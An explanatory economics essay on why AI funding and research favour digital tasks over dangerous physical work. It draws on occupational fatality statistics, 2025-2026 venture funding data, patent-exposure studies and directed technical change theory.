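# Why AI Investment Goes to Digital Tasks More Than to Dangerous Physical Work

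## What counts as digital work and as dangerous work

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now write computer programs and draft legal briefs, while people still climb roofs to lay shingles and fell trees with chainsaws. Programming and law are also among the safest occupations. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *National Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries in 2024* (2026), the official US count of deaths from injuries at work, lists 12 deaths in all computer and mathematical occupations and six in legal ones, compared with 1,032 among construction and extraction workers. Yet most of the money for AI, and much of the research, has gone to work done at a computer. Physical work gets a smaller share of the money, though this may be changing, as funding for robots and self-driving vehicles rose sharply in 2026.

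Some explanations of the pattern are economic and concern what sells, what danger costs an employer, and how tax law treats machines. Others concern engineering problems, namely a shortage of data and the difficulty of building a machine that can work on a wet roof. All of them require a way to tell which work is digital and which is dangerous.

### Tasks and occupations

Economists who study automation, the use of machines or software to do work that people did before, look at tasks more than at whole jobs. A task is a unit of work within a job, such as drafting a letter or felling a tree. A machine usually takes over only some of a worker's tasks. The College Board's *Roofers*, a careers page for American students, lists setting up scaffolding and clearing snow as part of the work, along with estimating the materials and labour for a job. Software could take over the estimating, but people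 would still have to work on the roof.

The usual catalogue of tasks is O*NET, a US government database that divides the economy into 1,016 occupations and lists tasks for 923 of them. The *Task Statements* file in its 2026 release has 18,838 entries, each belonging to one occupation. A task is "core" if its relevance score is at least 67% and its average importance rating is at least 3. All other tasks are "supplemental".

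O*NET's *Fallers* lists 18 tasks for tree fallers. The task with the highest importance score is to stop the saw, pull the bar out of the cut and "run to safety as tree falls". Judging a tree's twist, rot and lean to control where it lands scores nearly as high. The O*NET database also scores broader activities. General physical activity scores 84 for fallers and 17 in the entry for *Software Developers*, while working with computers scores 3 for fallers and 90 for developers. In the survey behind these pages, 88% of fallers said they face hazardous equipment every day, and 99% of developers said they never do.

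### Digital or physical, safe or dangerous

A task is digital if its inputs and outputs can both pass through a computer. Preparing legal briefs and opinions, the first duty on O*NET's *Job Duties Custom List* for lawyers, qualifies because both the source material and the finished work are documents. Felling a tree does not qualify. A camera might capture some of what the faller sees in the trunk, but the output is a tree on the ground, which a computer can't deliver.

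The boundary between physical and digital work can move. Inspecting a damaged roof to decide on a repair is physical work if someone has to go up and press on the boards. If a drone's photographs are good enough for that decision, the inspection becomes a digital task that a person or a program can do from an office.

O*NET, the government's occupational database, does not label tasks as digital or physical. Its *What's New?* page (2026) describes a planned revision that will add remote work and screen exposure to the data on working conditions, which would help. For now, researchers make their own labels. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, gave a language model each occupation's name and task descriptions and had it mark every task as digital or physical. They then weighted the results by employment and pay. They estimate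 that 88% of management work is digital, compared with 71% of work in architecture and engineering and 70% of legal work. These figures are rough because a one-line description is seldom enough to tell whether somebody has to be on site.

Dangerous physical work is work done by hand or on site with a rate of death or serious injury well above the average for all jobs. Digital work is rarely dangerous in this sense, because a person whose whole task passes through a computer can work miles from any physical hazard. Physical work, however, ranges from harmless to lethal, so whether a job is physical doesn't settle whether it is dangerous. The workers in O*NET's *Laundry and Dry-Cleaning Workers* sort and count items from the dryers, then fold, wrap or hang them, and folding is about as safe as typing. Truck driving is also physical work, but truck drivers die on the job at nearly eight times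 the average rate.

Investors use "physical AI" to mean AI that controls robots, vehicles, drones and other machines. This includes a company that teaches a robot to fold shirts, even though its success would take nobody out of a dangerous job. A rise in spending on physical AI therefore does not necessarily mean a rise in spending on AI for dangerous work.

Pilots' work is hard to classify. An airline pilot gets much of the important information from instruments, and on many aircraft the controls send signals to a computer, so parts of the job are almost digital. The danger to the pilot comes from being aboard, so remote control would remove it without any automation.

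### Who dies at work, and how

The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 5,070 fatal work injuries in the United States in 2024, or one every 104 minutes. That was 4% fewer than in 2023. The rate was 3.3 deaths per 100,000 full-time equivalent workers, where two people working half time count as one. It has fallen little since 2015, when it was 3.4, and it rose to 3.7 in 2022 before declining again (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Fatal work injuries down in 2024*, 2026). The count for 2025 is due on 16 December 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics release calendar, 2026).

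Fatal injury rates vary greatly around the average, as the table below shows. The rates and deaths come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Rate and number of fatal work injuries in selected occupations*. The last column, calculated by dividing deaths by the rate, is only a rough estimate of how many full-time workers each occupation has.

| Occupation (US, 2024) | Deaths per 100,000 full-time equivalents | Deaths | Implied workforce |
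|---|---|---|---|
| Logging workers | 110.4 | 51 | 46,000 |
| Fishing and hunting workers | 88.8 | 24 | 27,000 |
| Roofers | 48.7 | 104 | 214,000 |
| Structural iron and steel workers | 37.8 | 14 | 37,000 |
| Refuse and recycling collectors | 37.4 | 36 | 96,000 |
| Aircraft pilots and flight engineers | 36.7 | 73 | 199,000 |
| Truck drivers and driver/sales workers | 25.7 | 950 | 3.7 million |
| Grounds maintenance workers | 20.9 | 239 | 1.1 million |
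| Farmers, ranchers and agricultural managers | 19.4 | 175 | 900,000 |
| Construction labourers | 15.8 | 334 | 2.1 million |
| Electricians | 5.3 | 53 | 1 million |
| Registered nurses | 0.4 | 13 | 3 million |

A logger's risk of dying at work is about 33 times the average. But there are few loggers, and most deaths happen in occupations with lower rates. The first six occupations in the table had 302 deaths combined, fewer than construction labourers alone. Truck drivers have a lower rate than any of those six, but they had almost a fifth of all work deaths in the country. Whether to start with logging or trucking therefore depends on whether the goal is to protect the workers at greatest risk or to prevent the most deaths. Trucking is also a much larger market for a company that hopes to sell machines, with 3.7 million drivers compared with 46,000 loggers.

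The rates for small occupations are imprecise. The bureau takes its employment figures from a household survey, which has sampling error, and a few more or fewer deaths among 27,000 fishers and hunters would change their rate considerably. There is also no agreed cut-off for "well above the average". Loggers and roofers qualify on any reading, but electricians, at 5.3, are arguable.

Broad occupational groups can also mislead. Wang and colleagues' labels make management the most digital of the three fields above, yet 314 people in management occupations died of work injuries in 2024. The US classification includes farmers and ranchers in that group, and 175 of the deaths are in the table's farming row.

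Transportation incidents were the biggest cause of death, killing 1,937 workers, or 38.2% of the total. Of these, 1,146 died in roadway incidents and 369 were on foot when a vehicle hit them. Those pedestrian deaths were up 19% in a year. Falls, slips and trips killed 844 workers, 370 of them in construction and extraction jobs. Another 756 died from contact with objects, equipment, animals or other people, a category that includes falling loads and running machinery. Violence accounted for 733 deaths, harmful substances and environments for 687, and explosions and fires for 93.

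These deaths include 410 drug or alcohol overdoses, counted under harmful substances, and 263 suicides, counted under violence. Together they make up 13% of the total, and it is hard to see how automating the task would have prevented them. The bureau sorts deaths by occupation and by event, so its statistics show how many roofers died or how many workers fell, but not how many died while doing a particular task. Anyone who wants to know how many lives a given machine might save has to estimate the number of deaths by task.

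Deaths are the best-recorded harm at work, but they are a small part of the total. Private employers reported 2.5 million non-fatal injuries and illnesses in 2024, the fewest since the data series began in 2003, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer-Reported Workplace Injuries and Illnesses* (2026).

Europe looks broadly similar. Eurostat counted 3,367 deaths from accidents at work in the European Union in 2024 (*Accidents at work claimed 3 367 lives in the EU in 2024*, 2026). Construction had the most deaths, with 776, followed by transport and storage with 537 and manufacturing with 466, according to the breakdown The Brussels Times took from Eurostat (*Workplace deaths rise across EU in 2024 despite fewer non-fatal injuries*, 2026).

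### The world, and the harm that injury counts miss

The standard global estimate comes from the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour. Its *A call for safer and healthier working environments* (2023) puts deaths from work in 2019 at 2.93 million. Accidents caused about 330,000 of them and disease the other 2.6 million. A further 395 million workers had a non-fatal injury. Agriculture, forestry, fishing, mining, construction and manufacturing together account for about 200,000 fatal injuries a year, 60% of the world total.

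The US census of fatal work injuries counts an illness only if an injury set it off, so it leaves out nearly all deaths from work-related disease. Much of that disease comes from physical work. The ILO and the World Health Organization jointly estimated that in 2016, dust, gases and fumes at work killed about 450,000 people, asbestos 209,000 and silica 42,000. A stonecutter who dies of silicosis at 70 appears in none of the accident figures, so rates of fatal injury understate the harm physical work does.

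Desk work can also be deadly. In those estimates, the largest single risk factor was working 55 hours or more a week, which accounted for about 745,000 deaths, twice as many as injuries caused. Injuries still took away more years of healthy life (26.4 million against 23.3 million), probably because they strike people younger. Such long hours are common in some offices, but also in truck cabs and workshops. More recently, the ILO linked over 840,000 deaths a year to long hours, job insecurity, harassment and similar pressures (Antigua News Room, *840,000 Annual Deaths Linked to Workplace Stress Risks*, 2026). AI that shortened the working week in offices might save many lives, but it would not make roofers safer.

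### Three meanings of investment

"Investment in AI capability" can mean money for companies, research effort, or adoption by employers, and the three can move separately.

Money is the easiest form of AI investment to count. It includes the venture capital that start-ups raise and what large firms spend on their own models and data centres. Funding totals show what investors expect to be profitable, but they are a poor guide to which tasks the money supports, because a company that builds a general language model may sell it for almost any use.

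Research effort is what scientists and engineers spend their time on, and both patents and benchmarks give evidence of it. Benchmarks are standard sets of test problems that developers use to compare their systems. Wang and colleagues matched 43 benchmarks for AI agents, containing 72,342 test tasks, to the occupations in the government database. The tasks cluster heavily in computer and mathematical work, which by their count makes up 7.6% of US employment. Management accounts for 1.4% of the tasks and legal work for 0.3%, although both are largely digital. Being digital is therefore not enough to attract researchers, and any explanation for the neglect of roofing must also be consistent with the neglect of management.

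The same collection is weaker evidence about physical work. Only two of the 43 benchmarks, with 490 test tasks between them, come under the heading "physical". Wang and colleagues set out to survey digital agents, programs that act in settings such as a web browser or a desktop, so most robotics research was outside their scope. The low count therefore doesn't show that researchers ignore robots. Patents allow a fairer comparison because they cover machines as well as software.

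Adoption is what employers buy and put to use, as measured by business surveys and counts of installed robots. It can lag well behind the other two, since a firm may wait years before it buys a machine that already works. It can also happen without them. For example, a logging company that replaces chainsaws with a harvester and an enclosed cab makes its crew safer but adds nothing to the funding totals for AI. Some dangerous work is done by people who have no employer to buy equipment for them. Of the people who died at work in the United States in 2024, 888 were self-employed, and a self-employed roofer who wants a machine has to pay for it out of their own income.

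Researchers also publish exposure scores, which rate how much a technology could do or assist with an occupation's tasks. These scores measure none of the three. An occupation can score high before any employer has bought the technology.

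## Where AI money and patents go

Funding totals are the most up-to-date evidence of what investors expect from AI. The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly statistical review from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, has the fullest breakdown by purpose. Its figures come from the data company Quid and cover private investment, meaning venture capital and private equity for AI companies that have raised more than $1.5 million since 2013. They exclude takeovers, stock market listings and anything a large company pays for out of its own revenue, such as a carmaker's in-house work on driverless cars or a search company's work on its own language models.

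### Private investment in 2025

Private AI investment was $344.7 billion in 2025, up 127.5% from 2024. Quid classifies this investment by focus area, and the table below shows 11 of the 25 areas that the index lists.

| Focus area | Private investment, 2025 ($bn) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| AI infrastructure, models, research and governance | 143.2 | 41.6% |
| Data management and processing | 31.6 | 9.2% |
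| Internet of things | 14.6 | 4.2% |
| Medical and healthcare | 11.8 | 3.4% |
| AI agents | 8.0 | 2.3% |
| Autonomous vehicles | 7.9 | 2.3% |
| Robotics | 7.8 | 2.3% |
| Defence | 5.3 | 1.5% |
| Legal technology | 3.8 | 1.1% |
| Accounting and finance | 2.6 | 0.8% |
| Drones | 1.4 | 0.4% |

Autonomous vehicles, robotics and drones account for $17.2 billion, or 5.0% of the total. All 25 areas together come to only $309 billion, so about a tenth of the money has no listed purpose. Excluding that money raises the share of the three physical categories to 5.6%. Adding defence and the internet of things (networked sensors and devices) would bring the physical share to almost 11%, but both areas probably include a good deal of pure software.

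A few very large deals dominate the year. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, raised $40 billion in one round, more than twice what the three physical categories received. Anysphere, which sells the coding assistant Cursor, raised $2.3 billion at a valuation of $29.3 billion. Physical Intelligence, which builds general-purpose software to control robots, raised $600 million at a valuation of $5.6 billion. That was a big round for a robotics company, but about a quarter the size of Anysphere's.

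Most of the imbalance comes from the first row of the table, the $143.2 billion for models and the infrastructure that supports them. Without that row, the physical share rises to 8.5%. Legal technology, accounting, human resources, marketing and creative content together received $15.3 billion, slightly less than vehicles, robots and drones, so the figures don't support the conclusion that investors simply prefer office work to machines.

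Classifying the first row as digital is partly a matter of judgement, since a general model has no fixed use. People currently use these models mostly for work at a computer, so the classification is reasonable, but the investment could eventually pay for other kinds of work.

### The first nine months of 2026

Start-ups of all kinds raised $510 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $440 billion in all of 2025, according to Crunchbase, a company that tracks start-up funding (SiliconANGLE, 2026). OpenAI and its rival Anthropic raised $217 billion of the 2026 total, or 43%. Physical AI companies reportedly raised $47.4 billion, about 9%, and roughly a third of that went to Waymo, the self-driving car company owned by Alphabet.

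Waymo raised $16 billion in February at a valuation of $126 billion, according to ION Analytics. *State of Robotics 2026* (2026), from the venture capital firm F-Prime, calls it the largest round in the history of autonomous vehicles. The round distorts any total that includes it. It makes up two-thirds of the $24.2 billion in funding and takeovers that ION Analytics counted for physical AI in North America in the first quarter.

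Private equity investment in autonomous vehicles grew even without Waymo. It totaled $23.26 billion between 1 January and 28 April 2026, compared with $10.18 billion in all of 2025, according to Vidal and Gupta (2026), who used data from S&P Global Market Intelligence. Subtracting Waymo's $16 billion leaves about $7.3 billion in four months, still around twice the average monthly rate for 2025.

The increase continued in the third quarter, when robotics start-ups raised $9.9 billion, up from $4.3 billion a year earlier, according to the Crunchbase data in Institutional Investor's *Hedge Funds Embrace Robotics*. About 75 private robotics companies that raised money in the past three years are now worth at least $1 billion, and 45 of them reached that valuation in 2026.

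International Business Times' *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (2026) gives Crunchbase's total for the quarter as $159 billion, of which AI companies took $102 billion, or 64%. Robotics therefore received only about 6% of all venture funding. Two companies, the data-software firm Databricks and the AI laboratory Safe Superintelligence, raised $5 billion each in the same quarter, together matching the entire robotics sector. Robotics funding still more than doubled from a year earlier, even though total venture funding was 25% lower than in the second quarter.

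AI's share of venture capital is even higher in the United States. Dominguez (2026), in *Global Venture Funding Hit $698B Through Q3 as Deal Count Fell 23%*, put it at 82.7% of the $515.8 billion in deals through September. A company that makes AI-controlled robots can count as an AI company, so this share doesn't measure investment in digital work alone.

Deal size may matter as much as what a company works on. Axios (2026) reported that American companies raised $412.7 billion in the first half of the year, over 81% of it in deals of $100 million or more. A company that builds a specialised machine for loggers has little use for a round that large and little chance of raising one.

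### China's spending on robots

The pattern looks most different in China. Chinese companies working on embodied AI (robots that perceive and act in their surroundings) raised 93.5 billion yuan ($13.8 billion) across 322 deals in the first half of 2026, five times as much as a year earlier, according to Yicai's *China's Embodied AI Financing Jumps Five Times to Nearly USD14 Billion* (2026). By comparison, private investment in Chinese AI companies of every kind totaled $12.4 billion in all of 2025, according to the AI Index. The two figures come from different data providers and different years, so they can't be used to calculate robotics' share of the total. Still, robots clearly receive a much larger share of AI funding in China than in the United States.

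Some of the money comes from the state. The National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund has bought into the robot makers Galbot and Deep Robotics, and local government investors such as Shenzhen Capital Group have backed at least 12 companies. Quid's private investment figures leave out government-backed funds. Stanford HAI cites one estimate that these funds put $184 billion into Chinese AI firms between 2000 and 2023. If state funds favour robots more than private investors do, the 5% share for 2025 is too low as a worldwide figure, though it's hard to say by how much.

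The Chinese companies are spending heavily on research into models for robots, collecting training data, and building the capacity to deliver products. Yicai attributes investors' enthusiasm partly to advances in large language models, which supports the idea that digital spending can also benefit robotics. But industry sources told Yicai that mass commercial use is still some way off. Liu Yinghang, a partner at the advisory firm Scale Partners, warned that "the bubble will only get bigger" if valuations rise while the robots are used only for demonstrations, marketing and research.

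### Why totals for robotics disagree

Estimates of robotics funding for 2025 vary widely. The AI Index reports $7.8 billion, while the investment data company PitchBook counts $27.7 billion in venture deals. *Robotics & Physical AI VC Trends* (Javaheri, 2026) breaks down the PitchBook total by type of robot.

Most of the difference probably comes from how PitchBook and the AI Index categorize companies. PitchBook's robotics figure includes makers of military drones, surgical robots, household robots, sensors and other parts. The AI Index counts defence, drones and healthcare separately, so it may list a company that makes surgical robots under healthcare. Adding the index's defence and drone categories to its robotics figure gives $14.6 billion, which closes about a third of the gap. The index also covers only AI companies, while PitchBook can include robot makers that use fairly conventional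 software.

For the third quarter of 2025, the only period where the two can be compared directly here, Crunchbase reports $4.3 billion in robotics funding and PitchBook reports $5.9 billion. Neither figure is necessarily wrong, because the two companies track different sets of deals and define the sector differently.

Estimates of funding for autonomous vehicles differ even more. For 2025, the AI Index reports $7.9 billion, S&P Global $10.2 billion, and F-Prime $0.9 billion, so the highest figure is 11 times the lowest. F-Prime said companies were spending money they had already raised. Its total for 2024 was $8.4 billion, including $5.6 billion raised by Waymo, so on its numbers funding fell sharply in 2025 and then rose to at least $16 billion in early 2026. S&P Global's figure suggests that funding was still substantial in 2025.

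Data providers' totals are much closer when they don't have to decide what counts as a robot. For all venture capital in the third quarter of 2026, Crunchbase counted $159 billion and the accounting firm KPMG counted $170.9 billion, a difference of about 7%, according to Financial News' *AI megadeals drive venture capital to $170.9bn in third quarter* (2026).

Trends within one provider's data are more reliable than comparisons between providers. PitchBook's total for robotics rose from $13.7 billion in 2024 to $27.7 billion in 2025, and robotics' share of all venture capital rose from 3.5% to 5.5%. Part of the increase came from an exceptional second quarter, when a few large late-stage deals pushed the quarterly total to $11.9 billion. In the fourth quarter, robotics' share was 4.5%.

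### How much of the money is for dangerous work

None of these totals measures investment in dangerous work. The table shows what PitchBook's robotics figure contains.

| Segment (worldwide, 2025) | Venture funding ($bn) | Deals | Largest known part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence and security | 8.0 | 234 | Uncrewed aircraft, 6.2 |
| Industrial | 5.9 | 201 | Assembly and manufacturing robots, 4.2 |
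| Consumer | 5.3 | 94 | Not given |
| Software and AI | 3.4 | 124 | AI autonomy platforms, 2.5 |
| Medical and healthcare | 1.9 | 83 | Surgical robots, 1.1 |
| Hardware and components | 1.5 | 134 | Sensors and vision systems |
| Logistics and warehousing | 1.2 | 81 | Not given |

Agricultural and food robots make up most of the remaining half a billion dollars or so. Defence and consumer robots together account for 48% of the total. Consumer robots, such as companions and domestic helpers, have little to do with dangerous work. Military robots are harder to classify, because a ground vehicle that carries supplies under fire protects soldiers. But it doesn't make work safer for roofers or truck drivers, and many of the drones are for surveillance.

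PitchBook's industrial robotics segment includes a category for robots that work in hazardous environments. Companies in this category raised $681 million in 60 deals in 2025, almost 128% more than in 2024. That is 2.5% of PitchBook's robotics total and less than a fifth of what the AI Index counts for legal technology, although law is among the safest fields of work. One fourth-quarter round, $281.4 million for Juxie Intelligent, makes up about 41% of the $681 million, so the rapid growth came from rather few companies.

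The "hazardous environment" segment doesn't match the jobs in which people most often die. Javaheri names energy, mining and heavy manufacturing as the industries buying robots in this segment. Kodama Systems, which develops remotely operated and autonomous machines for thinning forests, is listed with agricultural robots, under farming vehicles and drones. It raised $7 million in October 2025, at about half its previous valuation. Construction has no segment of its own, so funding for a bricklaying or roofing robot would be in the industrial figures or elsewhere.

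Self-driving vehicles are closer to truck driving, a job that kills many people, but the biggest funding round went to a robotaxi company. F-Prime's slides show close to 200 million driverless miles for each of the two leading robotaxi fleets, while the largest figure for driverless trucks is about 250,000 miles. Robotaxis may well prevent crashes that kill passengers and pedestrians, which would be a large benefit, but truck driving is as dangerous as before.

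A deliberately generous estimate of investment in AI for dangerous physical work adds PitchBook's figure for hazardous-environment robots to the AI Index's full figure for autonomous vehicles, including taxis. The total is $8.6 billion, or 2.5% of private AI investment in 2025. The true amount could be higher, since some assembly and warehouse robots also prevent injuries. It could be much higher in the long run if general models turn out to be what robots in mines and on building sites need. Nobody can tell from funding data whether that will happen, because investors don't know which uses will work.

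### Matching patents to tasks

Patents record research effort more directly, since each one describes a particular invention. Economists use them to study, for example, whether wages affect what gets invented. Researchers can also compare the text of patents with the task descriptions in O*NET.

The economist Michael Webb did this in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Labor Market* (2020). His method has five steps:

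1. Collect the patents for one technology by searching for key terms. For robots, the term is "robot" itself. For AI, the search uses phrases such as "neural network" and "deep learning".
2. Run a program over the patent titles that identifies each verb and its object. A title about diagnosing a disease, for example, gives the pair "diagnose, disease".
3. Group related nouns under a broader concept, using a dictionary that arranges words by meaning, and work out what share of all the pairs in that technology's patents each pair represents.
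4. Extract verb-noun pairs from the O*NET task descriptions in the same way, and give each pair the share it had in the patents.
5. Average the results over all the tasks in an occupation, giving more weight to the tasks that matter more in the job.

In symbols, the exposure of an occupation to a technology is

E = Σ wₖFₖ / Σ wₖnₖ

where the sums run over the occupation's tasks, wₖ is the weight of task k, nₖ is the number of verb-noun pairs in its description, and Fₖ is the sum of those pairs' shares in the patents. Imagine an occupation with two equally important tasks and one pair in each. If the first pair makes up 0.4% of the pairs in robot patents and the second never occurs, the occupation scores 0.2%. A number like this means little by itself, so Webb ranks the occupations and compares their percentiles.

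Webb finds that robots, software and AI expose different groups of workers. Exposure to robots is highest in manual jobs such as forklift driving and crane operation, and among workers with the least schooling. Exposure to software is concentrated more in middle-wage jobs. Exposure to AI is highest among well-educated workers, with clinical laboratory technicians, chemical engineers and optometrists near the top, because so many AI patents involve detecting patterns and making judgements. Webb also tested the method on historical data and found that employment and wages fell in occupations with high exposure to robots and software as those technologies spread.

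Inventors have patented many machines that move, lift and assemble things. Webb's comparison shows that the inventions classed as AI were aimed more at cognitive tasks, even before ChatGPT appeared in 2022 and the present boom in language models began.

Because the method matches words, a patent for a robot that lifts boxes on a level factory floor can raise the score of anyone whose task description mentions lifting similar objects, including someone who lifts them on a wet slope. The method can also miss real matches. If a patent title refers to harvesting timber and the O*NET entry refers to felling trees, the program may find no connection because the verbs differ. A high robot score shows only that inventors have worked on something described in similar words, not that the machine works or would work outdoors.

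### Later patent studies

Researchers have since dealt with part of the vocabulary problem. Leonid Kogan, Dimitris Papanikolaou, Lawrence Schmidt and Bryan Seegmiller turn the text of a patent and the description of a job into lists of numbers that represent the meanings of their words, and calculate how similar the lists are. "Harvest" and "fell" can then count as related. The method also works for old patents, so researchers can use it to compare AI with earlier technologies.

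Huben Liu joined Papanikolaou, Schmidt and Seegmiller to make that comparison in *Technology and Labor Markets* (2025), which covers almost two centuries of innovation. They find that over the twentieth century, technological progress consistently raised demand for occupations that required more education, paid higher wages and employed a larger share of women. They then use a model of the labour market to work through several scenarios for AI. The model predicts that demand will instead shift toward occupations that require less education, pay less and employ a larger share of men.

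Earlier machines mostly replaced physical effort and, later, routine processing, which made the remaining work of educated people more valuable. AI differs because it can do some of that remaining work itself. Roofing and logging are the kind of occupations the model predicts will benefit, since their workers have little formal education and are overwhelmingly male. If the prediction is right, AI could increase the number of people in dangerous jobs, or at least slow its decline, without anyone intending it. But the model's prediction depends on AI continuing to lack physical skills, and cheap, capable robots would change the result.

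### What patents leave out

Patents are an incomplete record of AI research, and they probably overrepresent physical machines. Competitors can easily copy a new gripper or cutting head once it is on sale, so its inventor has a strong reason to patent it. A company can instead keep its method for training a language model as a trade secret. Other AI researchers publish their methods or release their code and never file for a patent. In the United States, a computer program that merely carries out an abstract idea doesn't qualify for a patent.

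A count of patents may therefore overstate physical invention relative to digital invention. The investment and patent figures also cover different periods. Patent offices usually publish an application about 18 months after the first filing, so most of the robotics work that investors paid for in 2026 does not yet appear in published applications. A patent count also treats a minor improvement to a conveyor belt much like a breakthrough, unless the researcher weights them differently.

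### Who actually uses AI

Data on use avoid some of these problems because they don't require guessing what a technology might do. McKinsey, a consulting firm, surveys organisations every year, and Stanford HAI reproduces the results. In 2025, 88% of respondents said their organisation used AI in at least one business function, up from 78% in 2024. The highest rates were for knowledge management in business, legal and professional services and for software engineering in the technology sector, both at 58%. Marketing and sales in consumer goods and retail followed at 51%.

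AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps on their own, were much less common. Even in information technology and knowledge management, two of the functions where agents were used most, about two-thirds or more of respondents reported no use. The technology sector was ahead, with 24% using agents at scale in software engineering. These figures are a year old, and agents are changing quickly.

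One survey result goes against the general pattern. Manufacturing tied with software engineering, at 56%, as the function where respondents most often reported cost savings from AI. Factories that adopt AI seem to benefit from it about as often as software teams do. However, the survey relies on managers' accounts of their own organisations, and savings in manufacturing might come from better scheduling or fault prediction, without changing who works next to the machine.

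*Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025), by Kunal Handa and colleagues at Anthropic, gives more direct evidence of which workers use AI than a survey of business functions can. It matches millions of conversations with the company's Claude model to the tasks in O*NET. Computer and mathematical occupations accounted for 37.2% of the conversations, and farming, fishing and forestry for 0.1%. The data date from around the start of 2025 and come from one company's chatbot, which is popular with programmers. They also exclude AI used in machines such as farm robots, because they cover only chatbot conversations.

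Surveys of workers show a smaller gap. In *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024), the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that over 40% of Americans in management, business and computer occupations used generative AI at work, compared with about 20% of blue-collar workers. Both results can be true because a roofer who uses a chatbot once a week to write an estimate counts as a user in a survey but adds little to the volume of conversations.

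For machines, the nearest equivalent is the number of industrial robots employers install. Installations were flat worldwide in 2024 and fell in the United States, Germany and Italy, while China's share of the total rose from 51.1% to 54%. Those robots predate the surge in funding, and most of what investors paid for in 2025 and 2026 has not yet reached workplaces.

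## How expected profit steers inventors

Companies that make robots, drones and self-driving vehicles received about 5% of private AI investment in 2025. According to an old idea in economics, inventors and their backers choose projects by how much they expect to earn from them. Economists call its modern form directed technical change. This theory can explain why office software attracts more money than machines for roofers, but under different assumptions it predicts the reverse.

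In an early version of this idea, the British economist John Hicks argued in 1932 that when something firms need, such as labour, becomes expensive, people invent ways to use less of it. In *Distorted Innovation* (2023), the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu traces later work on the idea. H. J. Habakkuk argued in 1962 that a shortage of skilled workers shaped American machinery in the nineteenth century, and Robert Allen later suggested that Britain industrialised first because its labour cost more than labour elsewhere in Europe or in China. In the 1960s, theorists tried to build the idea into models of economic growth, but assumed a rule for the direction of invention, and their results depended on the rule they picked.

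Models from the late 1990s onward replaced the rule with the assumption that inventors compare profits. In *Directed Technical Change*, Acemoglu (2002) identified two main forces in such models. The price effect draws inventors toward whatever is scarce and therefore expensive, while the market-size effect draws them toward whatever is abundant, because more people will use the invention.

### A choice between two technologies

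The model has two sectors, whose products combine into the economy's total output. Acemoglu applies it to pairs such as clean and dirty energy, but the sectors can also be digital work (sector 1) and physical work (sector 2). Each sector has its own workers and machines (including software). A fixed number of scientists choose which sector to invent for. A scientist who invents a machine owns it and can sell it for more than it costs to make, because imitators are less efficient.

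In the simplest version, the output from one type of machine is proportional to x^(1−β) × L^β. Here x is the number of machines of that type, L is the number of workers in the sector, and β is a number between 0 and 1 for the weight of labour in production. Firms buy machines until one more would add no more revenue than it costs. They therefore buy

x = [p(1 − β)/q]^(1/β) × L

where p is the price of the sector's product and q is the price of a machine. Demand for machines grows in proportion to the workforce, since each worker needs equipment. It also grows when the product sells for more, because extra output is then worth more.

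If inventors in both sectors earn the same margin on each machine, profit depends only on how many they sell. Dividing one sector's sales by the other's gives the relative profit from innovation:

π₂/π₁ = (p₂/p₁)^(1/β) × (L₂/L₁)

On the left, π₂ is the profit from a new machine for physical work and π₁ is the profit from one for digital work. On the right, p₂/p₁ is the price of physical output relative to digital output, and L₂/L₁ is the number of physical workers relative to digital workers. The price term is the price effect, and the worker term is the market-size effect.

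Suppose β is two-thirds, so that the exponent 1/β is 1.5, and the physical sector has half as many workers as the digital one. At equal prices, an invention for physical work earns half as much as one for digital work. If physical output sells for twice the price of digital output, the ratio becomes 2^1.5 × ½, or about 1.41, so the physical invention earns about 41% more. The two earn the same when physical output sells for about 1.6 times the price of digital output.

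### Which effect wins

Prices do not stay still when the workforce changes. More physical workers produce more physical output, which pushes its price down, so the two effects work against each other. The outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one kind of labour can replace the other. Once the model's market prices go into the formula, relative profit is proportional to

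(L₂/L₁)^((σ−1)/σ) × (N₁/N₂)^(1/σ)

where N₁ and N₂ are the levels of digital and physical technology. If σ is 2, doubling the number of physical workers raises the relative profit from physical inventions by 41%. If σ is 0.5, the same change cuts it in half. The market-size effect wins when σ is above one, and the price effect wins when it is below one.

The second term matters more for AI. When digital technology improves, digital output gets cheaper relative to physical output, and inventing for physical work becomes more profitable. If digital technology improves tenfold while physical technology stays the same, the profit from physical inventions relative to digital ones rises about threefold when σ is 2 and a hundredfold when σ is 0.5.

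Path dependence has the opposite effect, because research builds on earlier research and a field that is ahead can be an easier place to make the next discovery. Acemoglu measures this with δ, which is at least 0 and below 1, and uses η for how productive each field's research is. Scientists then compare η × N^δ × π across the two fields. With path dependence included, a digital lead multiplies the relative reward for physical research by (N₁/N₂)^(1/σ−δ).

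If δ is less than 1/σ, the exponent is positive, and scientists all move to the sector that has fallen behind until the economy returns to a steady balance. If δ is greater than 1/σ, any lead grows, and from almost any starting point only one of the two technologies keeps advancing. Since δ is always below 1, this can't happen when σ is 1 or less. In this model, profit-seeking inventors will therefore abandon physical work for good only if digital work is a fairly close substitute for it.

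"Behind" here means behind the steady balance, which depends on η. If inventions for physical work are hard to make (a low η), physical technology can lag far behind digital technology without creating any incentive to close the gap. η could be low because of a lack of training data or the mechanics of robots, neither of which has much to do with demand.

Evidence for the market-size effect comes mostly from medicine. Amy Finkelstein studied American policies that enlarged the market for certain vaccines, including a 1991 recommendation that all infants receive the hepatitis B vaccine. She estimated that clinical trials for the relevant vaccines became 2.5 times as likely. Acemoglu and Joshua Linn studied how drug development responded to the ageing of the baby boomers, which changed the number of patients for different drugs at different times. In their baseline estimate, a 1% larger market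 was associated with 4% more new non-generic drugs.

However, need does not create a market unless someone can pay to meet it. Acemoglu cites a finding from his work with other economists that medical research worldwide responds to the burden of disease in rich countries but not in poor ones. Similarly, a farm labourer in a low-wage country may face severe risks and still represent almost no revenue to a company that makes farm robots.

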